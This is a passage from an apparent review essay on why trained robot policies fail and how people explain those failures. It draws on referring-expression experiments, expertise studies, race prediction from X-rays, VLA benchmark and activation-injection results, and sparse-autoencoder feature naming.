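For the robot that drops mugs at the right end of the counter, it matters most how often people mention position. We can't learn this from Degen and colleagues, who told speakers that words like "left" would be useless because the listener saw the same objects in a different arrangement. Viethen and Dale (2011), in *GRE3D7*, asked 280 people to describe a marked ball among seven balls and cubes for a friend looking at the same scene, so words like "left" would have made sense. Participants completed the sentence "Please pick up the ...", producing 4,480 descriptions. Colour appeared in 98.7 per cent of them and size in 57.8 per cent. A spatial relation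 to another object, such as "on top of the cube", appeared in 13.4 per cent, and the ball's location in the scene, such as "on the left", in 1.8 per cent.

The comparison is slightly biased against position, because speakers often needed colour or size to identify the ball but never needed its position. The researchers also put the ball near the middle of the scene, where "on the left" seldom describes it well. An earlier experiment with only three objects per scene gave a much higher figure. Viethen and Dale (2008), in *The Use of Spatial Relations in Referring Expression Generation*, found an unneeded spatial relation in 36.6 per cent of 630 descriptions. Among speakers who used relations in only some descriptions, the figure was 62.1 per cent for the first two scenes and fell as they realised that they could do without them.

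People are therefore willing to mention position, at least when they are new to a scene. They tend to describe it relative to a nearby object, which could mislead someone repairing a robot. An owner who says the robot drops "the mug next to the kettle" has given the position correctly, but a technician may investigate the kettle first.

Every description in the 2011 collection also named the type of object, and for everyday objects the type depends heavily on shape. Landau, Smith and Jones showed in 1988 that people rely on shape from an early age. They gave a made-up name to an unfamiliar object and asked two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults which other objects had the same name. Participants mostly chose objects of the same shape, even if the size was very different or the material had changed. This shape bias was stronger in adults than in the youngest children, and weaker when the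 researchers asked for a match without using a name. The bias suggests that an owner who reports trouble with "mugs" will expect the same trouble with a plastic mug but not with a steel ladle, and will be wrong about both if the real cause is a shiny surface.

### From naming to explaining

The speakers in these experiments had to distinguish one object from the others in view, not explain a failure. Some causes of failure affect every object in view, so mentioning them doesn't help a listener pick one out. For example, a kitchen lamp shines on every mug on the counter, and the camera's viewpoint is the same for all of them. Speakers leave such things out when identifying an object, but that is weak evidence that they would leave them out when asked what went wrong.

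Explanations usually involve a different comparison. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that people who ask "why?" often mean "why this rather than that?", and that a good answer cites a difference between the causal histories of the two cases. Suppose the robot lifts the white mug on Monday and drops the same mug on Tuesday. Its colour, size, material and shape have not changed, so they can't explain the difference. The owner may instead remember that the mug stood at the other end of the counter on Tuesday, which the owner would have had little reason to mention when simply naming the mug.

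"Why the red mug and not the white one?" is a less helpful question. The two mugs in the original example differ in both colour and position, so either difference could answer it, and the naming experiments suggest that people will think of colour first. Research on explanation also suggests they will choose colour if the red mug is the only coloured one in the house. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people identify as the cause whichever condition is abnormal for the situation, much as speakers mention the colour of a blue banana. It is still a prediction that owners will blame properties in the order in which speakers name them.

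A contrast also helps only if the owner has noticed the difference. Comparing Tuesday with Monday is like the flicker task, but with a whole night instead of a blank screen between the two scenes, and the owner had no reason to study the counter on Monday. If the mug has moved six centimetres or the lamp has a new bulb, the owner may see no difference and conclude that the robot fails at random.

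## Do experts see the causes that novices miss?

Most people in the naming experiments had no special knowledge of the objects. A robot's owner could call a technician with years of experience with such machines. Whether that helps depends on what experience adds to a person's categories, which psychologists have studied mainly in people who know a lot about animals.

### What experience adds

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Nobody was an expert in both, so each group served as novices for the other group's animals. In the first experiment, participants listed the characteristics of animals, dogs, birds, four breeds of dog and four kinds of bird, with two minutes for each name.

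A feature counted as new at a given level only if the same person had not listed it at a broader one. If someone wrote "has wings" under both "bird" and "robin", it counted only for "bird". Outside their own field, people added far more new features for "dog" or "bird" than for specific names like "beagle" or "robin". Within their field, they added almost as many for the specific names, so those names had become much more informative to them.

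Four judges then sorted the features by type. The table shows the average number of new features that people added for each specific name.

| Type of feature | Dogs: experts | Dogs: novices | Birds: experts | Birds: novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and habitat | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.06 | 3.15 |
| Parts | 2.96 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Colour and size | 2.29 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

Experts listed more features of every type, but novices listed all three types too. The largest gap was in the behaviour of birds, which birdwatchers use to identify them. Experts also described parts in more detail, and bird experts added about twice as many parts with a modifier, such as "floppy ears", as novices did. The judges' remaining category, "none of the above", could include properties that only experts listed.

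In the second experiment, participants named pictures as quickly as they could. Bird experts gave a specific name to 74 per cent of the birds, while dog experts did so for 40 per cent of the dogs. For animals outside their field, the two groups together used specific names 21 per cent of the time, although they knew nearly all of those names when asked afterwards. Tanaka and Taylor explain the difference between bird and dog experts by noting that birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, whereas dog experts usually handle, train or breed one or two breeds.

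The third experiment measured how quickly people confirmed that a name matched a picture.

| Who judged which animals | Specific name | "Dog" or "bird" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |

Experts were about as fast with "robin" as with "bird", while novices took roughly 90 milliseconds longer with the specific name. Many of the same people took part in all three experiments, so the samples were not independent.

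Researchers disagree about whether expertise moves the basic level. Rosch and colleagues had speculated that for a fish expert it would lie at "trout" and "bass". Tanaka and Taylor argue that their own results do not show such a shift, because "dog" remains the broadest level at which the animals share a shape, whatever the viewer knows. They think experts only gain quicker access to the level below. Johnson and Mervis reported in 1997 that the basic level kept its privileged status among songbird experts, even as more specific names became easier to use. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, nevertheless describe expertise as a "downward shift" in recognition.

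Proffitt (1997), in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, repeated part of the original work by giving tree experts, birdwatchers and undergraduates Rosch and colleagues' masked-picture task. The earlier results replicated reasonably well for non-biological objects, but for plants and animals, no level met the criteria for a basic level. Her one-page report gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the experts differed from the students.

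For an owner choosing a technician, this dispute matters less than the fact that all the studies measure how specifically people categorize things, from "animal" to "bird" to "robin". Experts can use more of these levels. But a model may depend on a feature that doesn't correspond to any of them, such as the brightness of the photograph, and learning more species gives a birdwatcher no particular reason to notice that.

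A training experiment supports this distinction. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, showed students ten species of owl and ten of wading bird equally often over six days. Half the students learned the species names of the owls but called every wading bird a "wading bird", and the other half did the reverse. Before and after training, the students judged whether two pictures showed the same species. The researchers scored these judgments with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people tell the species apart more reliably. For the training pictures, the score rose from 1.87 to 4.13 for birds learned by species name, and from 1.66 to 2.21 for birds learned only as "owl" or "wading bird".

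Seeing the birds therefore helped students a little, but having to distinguish them helped much more. Students who had learned species of wading bird also became better at telling apart wading birds they had never seen, though the same training with owls helped little with new owls. If this carries over to robots, a technician who has spent years sorting failures by object and gripper will be good at telling similar objects or similar grippers apart, but may not have learned to notice the lamp's reflection, even if it was in every video.

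### What experience filters out

Experts can also miss large, unexpected objects in the images they are trained to read. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for small growths in the lungs. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw it either, so the experiment shows that expertise did not protect most of the radiologists from this error, but not that expertise caused it.

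Professional fingerprint analysts, however, were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in one of the prints they were comparing (Robson and Tangen, 2023, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*). Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, because the analysts were filtering out what did not matter to the match.

A gorilla has no bearing on whether two prints match, so ignoring it doesn't hurt the analyst's judgment. A technician may ignore the lamp in the same way, but the policy may depend on the lamp. Doctors can also miss relevant things. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology papers, in which the unexpected objects include a large breast mass as well as cartoon gorillas. According to the review, finding one abnormality can also make radiologists less likely to notice others. A technician who finds a worn gripper pad might likewise stop before checking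 the lighting, although nobody has tested this with robots.

### Race in X-rays

A gorilla is easy to recognise once someone points it out. Medical images are a harder case, because models extract information from them that specialists don't know how to find. These models are classifiers, so they output a label rather than an action, but we can still ask which features of the input change the output.

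Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and it stayed at 0.96 or above when a classifier trained on one collection was tested on another. For mammograms it was 0.81. Radiologists widely assume that they can't identify race from such images. The paper calls this a tacit belief and reports no experiment in which radiologists tried.

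The researchers then tested explanations that a specialist might propose. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65, far below the images themselves. Disease may still play some part, since a classifier trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. The researchers also tested bone density, because some studies report that it differs on average between racial groups. When they clipped the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, the AUC was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another, although some bone may have remained visible.

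Next they degraded the images with two kinds of filter. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes broad shapes, leaving edges and texture. The classifiers predicted race well with either filter until it was very strong. With a strong high-pass filter, they still predicted race from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
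|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or higher | Above 0.95 |
| Resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | Better than chance |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the areas that saliency maps highlight | 0.67 or higher |

The researchers also cut the images into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. They concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

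Like probes, these tests are better at locating information than at showing what a particular classifier uses. In the filter and square tests, the researchers trained classifiers on the altered images, and a classifier trained on whole images may rely on something else.

### Later explanations

Some of the information is fairly simple. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the layout of the image and kept only the number of pixels at each level of brightness. These counts alone gave an AUC of 0.77. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the view, also contribute a great deal. In a chest X-ray, the beam normally passes from back to front, but patients too ill to stand are often X-rayed at the bedside with a portable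 machine, whose beam passes from front to back. If the mix of views differs between racial groups in a hospital's records, the view carries information about race.

Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, also argue that such confounders, properties that vary with race in the data, explain the chest X-ray results. The case is clearer for heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the models were predicting known confounders instead of race. The chest X-ray classifiers, by contrast, did transfer, and they also performed well when all the images came from one machine or one hospital. Confounders common to many hospitals could explain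 both facts, but no one has yet accounted for the full accuracy on chest X-rays.

Radiologists have words for view and brightness, but they may have overlooked these explanations because they read an image for signs of disease and allow for the view before they start. In that respect, the X-ray case is more like the displayed score in Amidar than like a concept nobody has a word for.

Whether a model trained to diagnose disease uses race at all is also a separate question. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes earlier work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no racial shortcut. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that simple probes read race from three image models with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78, on a collection where Gichoya and colleagues' purpose-built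 classifier reached 0.98. However, MIT News (2024) reported that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups, and the researchers suspect demographic shortcuts. All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't settle whether diagnostic models use race.

### Showing experts what a classifier uses

Experts may do better if they don't have to guess. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) first found image changes that affect a classifier, then asked people to describe them. To find the changes, they trained an image generator, StylEx, to reproduce medical images so that each copy looked like the original and got a similar output from the classifier. They then raised and lowered the generator's internal values one at a time and kept the values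 that most often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 on its scale from 0 to 1.

For each value they kept, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed only in that value. A panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist (an ophthalmologist for eye images, a chest radiologist for X-rays) described the difference and discussed why it might matter to the classifier. The table gives some of their answers.

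| What the classifier predicts | Change that the panel described | Effect on the prediction | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | More likely | Known sign of heart disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | More likely | Sicker patients have bedside X-rays, which vary more in exposure |
| Low haemoglobin, from a photo of the eye | Thicker eyeliner | More likely | Eyeliner and low haemoglobin both go with sex and age |
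| Poorly controlled blood sugar, from a photo of the eye | Paler eyelid edge | More likely | Possibly a gland disease that is more common in diabetes |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | Bones stand out more | More likely | Possibly bone density, for reasons the data can't settle |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | Collarbones sit higher | Less likely | None that fits well |

The eyeliner result shows what the procedure adds. Eyeliner is a familiar word, but an eye specialist explaining a blood test has little reason to think of it. Lang and colleagues believe that technical or clinical experts working alone would probably have missed some of these associations. They had no comparison group, and their single panel reached its answers through discussion, so the study can't show how often independent experts would agree.

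The panel could also describe a change but not explain it. High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because studies report that they are admitted to hospital at higher rates. High collarbones should therefore have made the classifier more likely to predict Black race, but they made it less likely. The panel suggested that the training data might contain an unusual mix of patients and views, but did not settle on an explanation.

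Even the description can be wrong. Lang and colleagues attribute the same darker X-rays to overexposure in their results and to underexposure in their summary. A hospital that relied only on the text could adjust its machines in the wrong direction.

The procedure changes the image and measures the effect, so it provides stronger evidence than a saliency map. It can still be a fat-hand intervention, because changing one value inside the generator may alter other features along with the eyeliner. More conspicuous bones raised this classifier's prediction of Black race, yet Gichoya and colleagues removed much of the bone signal from their images with little loss of accuracy. Both results can hold if the images carry the same information in several places.

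Lang and colleagues report cases in which the experts could see a difference in the animation but could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. They do not say how many, so the share of this classifier's features that experts cannot describe remains unknown. Training may reduce that share, as it did for the chess grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero. The procedure also works best on standardised images such as X-rays, and it can work poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary, as they do in a kitchen.

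## What turns out to control trained policies?

Researchers can test an X-ray classifier only by altering its images, but with a robot they can also move an object and watch where the arm goes. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a soup tin landed on the floor after the basket was moved five centimetres. They wanted to know whether such a policy goes to the object in the instruction or repeats a movement towards the place where that object stood in training. The soup example is an illustration with no count of trials, so their case rests on experiments in which they changed the activity inside the policy.

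### Replaying one task during another

They mainly studied π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. One part of the model processes the camera images and the instruction. Another part, the action expert, has 18 layers and computes the arm's next 50 small movements.

The researchers first let the policy complete one task, A, and recorded the activity of the expert's last two layers at every step. They then gave it a different task, B, in a different scene. At each step of B, they replaced the activity in those two layers with the activity recorded at the same step of A, while the cameras still showed scene B. They call this activation injection. If the recorded activity represented an idea such as "pick up the soup", the arm might head for a suitable object in scene B. If it represented a path through space, the arm would repeat the path from task A.

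To score a step, they compared the arm's movement with its movement in ordinary runs of both tasks:

d = cos(injected run, A) − cos(injected run, B)

The cosine is 1 when two movements have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A d above 0.05 counts as following A, and a d below −0.05 counts as following B. Values in between are ties, which the headline figures exclude.

| Policy | Episodes | Followed A, without ties | Followed A, with ties | Completed B |
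|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

Ties matter most for X-VLA, where they make up 60 per cent of the steps. GR00T N1.5's fall from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent instead reflects a change in the sample and the measure. The second figure comes from a smaller set of 180 episodes and compares how the hand moved instead of what the policy commanded, and only 5.6 per cent of those cases were ties. Depending on which figure is used, the same model could be described as following A more often than not or hardly ever. The last column also shows that failing at B does not reliably indicate following A, since SmolVLA never completed B but followed A only about half the time.

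Several controls support the π0.5 result. Random activity of the same strength made the movements resemble A and B about equally often, so disturbing the policy is not enough to make it follow A. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activity in equal parts, 34 of 35 episodes still followed A. With one quarter recorded activity, four did. However, a run can count as following A even if the arm doesn't trace A's path from start to finish. In one set of runs, the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, and 87 per cent still counted as following A.

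A more serious limit is that the researchers replaced whole layers, the last two in the action expert, and little happens after them. π0.5 builds each movement from random noise, and when the researchers also reused the noise from the recording, the policy reproduced the recorded movement exactly. A policy that located every object perfectly by sight would probably also reproduce a recorded movement if someone overwrote its last two layers with the recording. So the 99.6 per cent result shows that these layers are enough to set the movement and that nothing after them corrects it against the scene. It is weak evidence that π0.5 goes to remembered places when nobody interferes. SmolVLA's lower rate is also hard to interpret, because the injection replaced only part of each layer's output.

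Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they gave the toy instruction, injecting activity from the block task made the arm stack the blocks in all 26 runs. When they gave the block instruction and injected activity from the toy task, the arm completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs.

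They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 injected runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and released there. It picked up the wrong block if one was in the way, and otherwise closed on nothing. The recorded activity therefore encodes a position. Without injection, the same policy still reached for the object in its new place. Grant and colleagues point out that they have not determined whether the encoded position is fixed in the workspace or relative to the rest of the scene. Shifting the whole scene together would distinguish the two.

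### Moving the objects instead

Tests that don't alter the network reveal more about ordinary behaviour. Most of them use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Its standard test scenes differ from the training scenes only by very small shifts in the objects' starting positions, and many VLAs succeed in more than 90 per cent of them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that such scores mostly reflect memory. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

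Their benchmark changes one thing at a time. The table averages its public results over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | New look for objects | New wording | Different table | Objects swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% |

Success in the first two columns doesn't show that a policy recognises the object, because the object hasn't moved and the policy can succeed by returning to the usual place.

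*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports a flaw in how people often run the benchmark. The usual software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the wording changes, so a policy may receive the original instruction instead of the reworded one. In a re-evaluation the paper cites, π0.5 received the new wording and still scored 96 per cent. Supplying the new instruction made more difference on another test, which asks for a new task in the same scene, where π0.5's score rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

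Swapping two objects is a large change, and smaller changes hurt performance less. Singh and Kanjilal measured how far they moved the object the arm had to pick up, and ran 200 trials of π0.5 at each distance.

| Distance moved | Success, along one side of the table | Success, along the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
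| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

At 35 cm, half of the runs were impossible for any policy, but π0.5 failed the feasible half too. Its performance declines gradually, with hardly any decline at 7 cm. A five-centimetre move evidently does not always cause failure, although the soup example moved the basket and this test moved the object to be picked up.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what the arm does when it fails. They labelled 381 runs of π0.5 in altered scenes or with altered instructions. In 69 per cent, the arm carried out a task from its training or a mixture of two such tasks. In 27 per cent, it did what the change required, or nearly so. In only 4 per cent did its movements become incoherent.

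Some of those runs separate the effect of the object from the effect of its position. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often went to the object now in the target's original position. When they also shifted that object after the swap, the arm followed it to its new position in all nine runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the failures are "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback". This suggests that the policy selects an object by its approximate training position, then uses the cameras to reach it.

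This account is more exact than the one Grant and colleagues give, and it fits the behaviour of their physical arm, which reached for a displaced object when nobody interfered. It also makes the feature that controls the policy hard to put into words, because "whatever stands roughly where the target stood in training" combines a place, a tolerance and a history that the robot's owner has probably never seen. An owner who watches the arm take the white mug instead of the red one would more naturally say that it mixes up the mugs, or the colours.

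### Viewpoint, starting pose, lighting and wording

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates for six of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | The same, without a wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60% | 17% | 16% | 4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
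| Wording | 82% | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| Lighting | 86% | 68% | 80% | 59% |
| Background | 92% | 93% | 79% | 80% |
| Object layout | 77% | 72% | 70% | 34% |

Some of the viewpoint changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away or far round to one side, so a drop in performance there is not surprising. Changing the robot's starting pose hurt OpenVLA-OFT the most in this test. That result is more telling, because someone who sees a robot miss a mug has little reason to mention how its elbow was bent beforehand.

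Lighting mattered less than one might expect. To find out why, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on. Three policies that perform well under changed lighting still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera's close-up view changes less with the light, which probably makes these policies less sensitive to lighting. The lamp in the earlier kitchen example might therefore affect one robot but not another, depending on where their cameras are.

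The layout row combines two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced success only slightly for several models, while moving the target reduced it much more. The policies could evidently ignore the added objects, but Fei and colleagues suspect the policies had learned the targets' usual positions instead of learning to recognize the targets.

The results for wording need the same caution as the appearance scores, because a policy that doesn't use the instruction will also succeed when the instruction is reworded. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. Grant and colleagues found that this depends on the scene. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of runs in the group where the objects in view reveal the task, but in 12 per cent in a group where ten tasks share one scene. The effect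 also varies by model. In the first group, π0.5 fell to 32 per cent and SmolVLA to zero.

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the object's name also had no statistically significant effect on where the hand ended up. Yet probes could identify the type of instruction from the internal activity of every language model-based policy the group tested, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The information was present in the network but had little influence on the movement in many scenes. Chen and colleagues add that an altered instruction sometimes makes π0.5 carry out a different task that it learned in training, so language does have some effect.

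In other policies, the appearance of the scene seems to determine which task the policy performs. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a can of Coke, a task found only in a different part of the collection. Each project had filmed a narrow range of scenes, with little overlap between projects, so the background or viewpoint indicates which project an image came from, and therefore which tasks are likely. The instructions differ much less between projects than the images do, which Xing and colleagues suggest makes the images the easier cue to learn.

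### Earlier cases in games and image recognition

Failures of this kind predate VLAs. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, which normally lies at the far right. Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that when the coin was placed elsewhere, agents trained on the normal levels often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still avoided obstacles on the way. A person watching them play the original levels would have said they were going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the error.

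Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers trained on a large set of labelled photographs relied more on texture than on shape. When a picture combined a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the networks tended to classify it as an elephant, while people called it a cat. People use shape to decide what to call new objects, so they could easily misjudge which new pictures such a network would classify correctly. However, they can see texture and have an ordinary word for it.

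In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers can use patterns people cannot see. They changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network mistake a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to identify real cats. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. People cannot mention such features when describing a scene, however well they know the policy.

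Those agents and classifiers each learned from a single game or a set of labelled pictures. VLAs start from models trained on a vast range of images and text, but an object's position during training still plays much the same role for them as the right-hand end of the level did for the CoinRun agents. It is harder to tell whether texture affects VLAs as it did the classifiers, because the object stays in the same place in these benchmarks. None of the robot experiments described here looked for patterns that people cannot see.

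### Newer models and more varied training

Newer models do better on some of these tests. The best existing policy that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 69.6 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent, about two points above π0.5, and *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) reports 85.2 per cent. Both new policies score about 98 per cent on the unaltered tasks, so a gap of at least ten points remains. *ΔWAM* made its clearest gains on starting pose, wording and image noise, but its method alone does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements.

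Swapped positions are still difficult. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports success rates of 54, 58, 37 and 20 per cent on the four groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 20, 17, 38 and 8 per cent for π0.5. Its average is about twice that of π0.5, but it does no better on the third group. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), trained on the standard LIBERO tasks, succeeds in 93 per cent of runs with new wording but only 18 per cent of runs with swapped positions.

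More demonstrations of the same kind don't seem to help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on between a quarter and all of the LIBERO data. Success after swapping objects or changing the task stayed at least 34 points below success in familiar scenes. Grant and colleagues cut the data for one group of tasks from 1,693 episodes to 168. Injection worked in 54 of 54 runs either way, but overwriting the last layers might produce that result with any amount of data.

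Varied demonstrations help much more. Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 pairs of scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements, for example because one scene is a left-right mirror image of the other. A policy can't fit both scenes by linking the instruction to one path. Average success after swaps rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The team also tried the idea on a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations in each condition.

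| How they used the 400 demonstrations | Success with objects in new positions |
|---|---|
| All in one layout | 3 of 40 |
| Spread over four layouts | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, with matching scenes trained together | 35 of 40 |

This is good evidence that the narrow range of positions in training caused much of the failure, since the number of demonstrations stayed the same. But the variety has to be visible in the policy's input images. Mirroring some scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

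Varying one property in training also does little to help a policy handle changes in another. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 varied runs, which raised its success from 56 to 93 per cent with new viewpoints but only from 22 to 30 per cent with new starting poses. In one group of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the destination varied in training but every instruction involved a bowl. After this training, when the instruction named a new destination, the policy went to the old one in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29. It still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

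Singh and Kanjilal did the most to remove position as a cue. They placed the objects at random in almost every training scene and gave their policy, RageVLA, an explicit list of objects and their positions. RageVLA succeeds in 59 per cent of runs after swaps. When the target moves 28 cm in one direction, it succeeds in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. They did not test the varied scenes and the list separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

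The list controls the arm. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it without changing the camera images, success in the original scenes fell from 97 to 22 per cent. But when objects look different, RageVLA succeeds 72 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal had not varied colours or textures in training, and a policy that no longer relies on an object's location has to recognise the object.

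## How much of a policy's inner working can be named in human terms?

Tests that move a mug or a camera reveal only the features that a tester thinks of changing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find others, but its features come without names, so someone has to work out what a feature represents before using it to explain a failure.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) named features by plotting each one's activity beside frames from robot videos, then looking up the episodes that activated it most. One feature was active whenever the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, so they called it "pre-grasp alignment". They sampled 120 features at random from OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, and found an identifiable event or visual state for 95 of them.

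A pattern that a person sees in ten episodes may not hold in the eleventh, so other researchers rely less on the observer's judgment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares directions inside a policy with the model's own representations of words, which links some of these internal directions to speed and direction of motion. Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule to choose names from a fixed list.

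### A rule for choosing names

Ahmed and colleagues wrote their list before they examined any internal activity. It contains states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the software records which of them are true in each frame. Let F be the frames on which a feature fires and X the frames on which a concept is true. Then

precision = |F ∩ X| / |F|

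recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|

Precision is how often the concept is true when the feature fires, and recall is how often the feature fires when the concept is true. Weak activity tends to spread over many kinds of frames, so the researchers try four definitions of "fires": any activity, or activity above 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the feature's maximum. A concept qualifies if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. The researchers name the feature after the qualifying concept with the highest recall.

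Take an invented feature and 10,000 frames, on 400 of which the gripper is about to close.

| Feature counts as firing above | Frames on which it fires | Gripper about to close | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of its maximum | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 180 | 153 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 120 | 111 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 80 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Only the last two rows reach a precision of 0.9, and of those, the 20 per cent level has the higher recall. Suppose a rival name, "gripper near the bowl", is true on at most 70 of the 80 strongest firings and has no higher precision at the other levels. Its precision is then at most 0.88, which is too low to qualify, so the feature is named "gripper closing next".

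The name must then meet the same threshold on episodes that the researchers did not use to fit the SAE or choose names. Suppose the gripper is about to close in 320 of the new frames, and the feature fires on 90 frames, 83 of which are among those 320. Precision is 0.92 (83/90) and recall is 0.26 (83/320). The name holds if the firings also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

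The minimum recall required to name a feature is low. This feature does not fire on 289 of the 400 frames in the table, and a feature that missed 95 per cent of them could still be given the same name. When this feature fires, the gripper is probably about to close, but its not firing is little evidence that the gripper will stay as it is.

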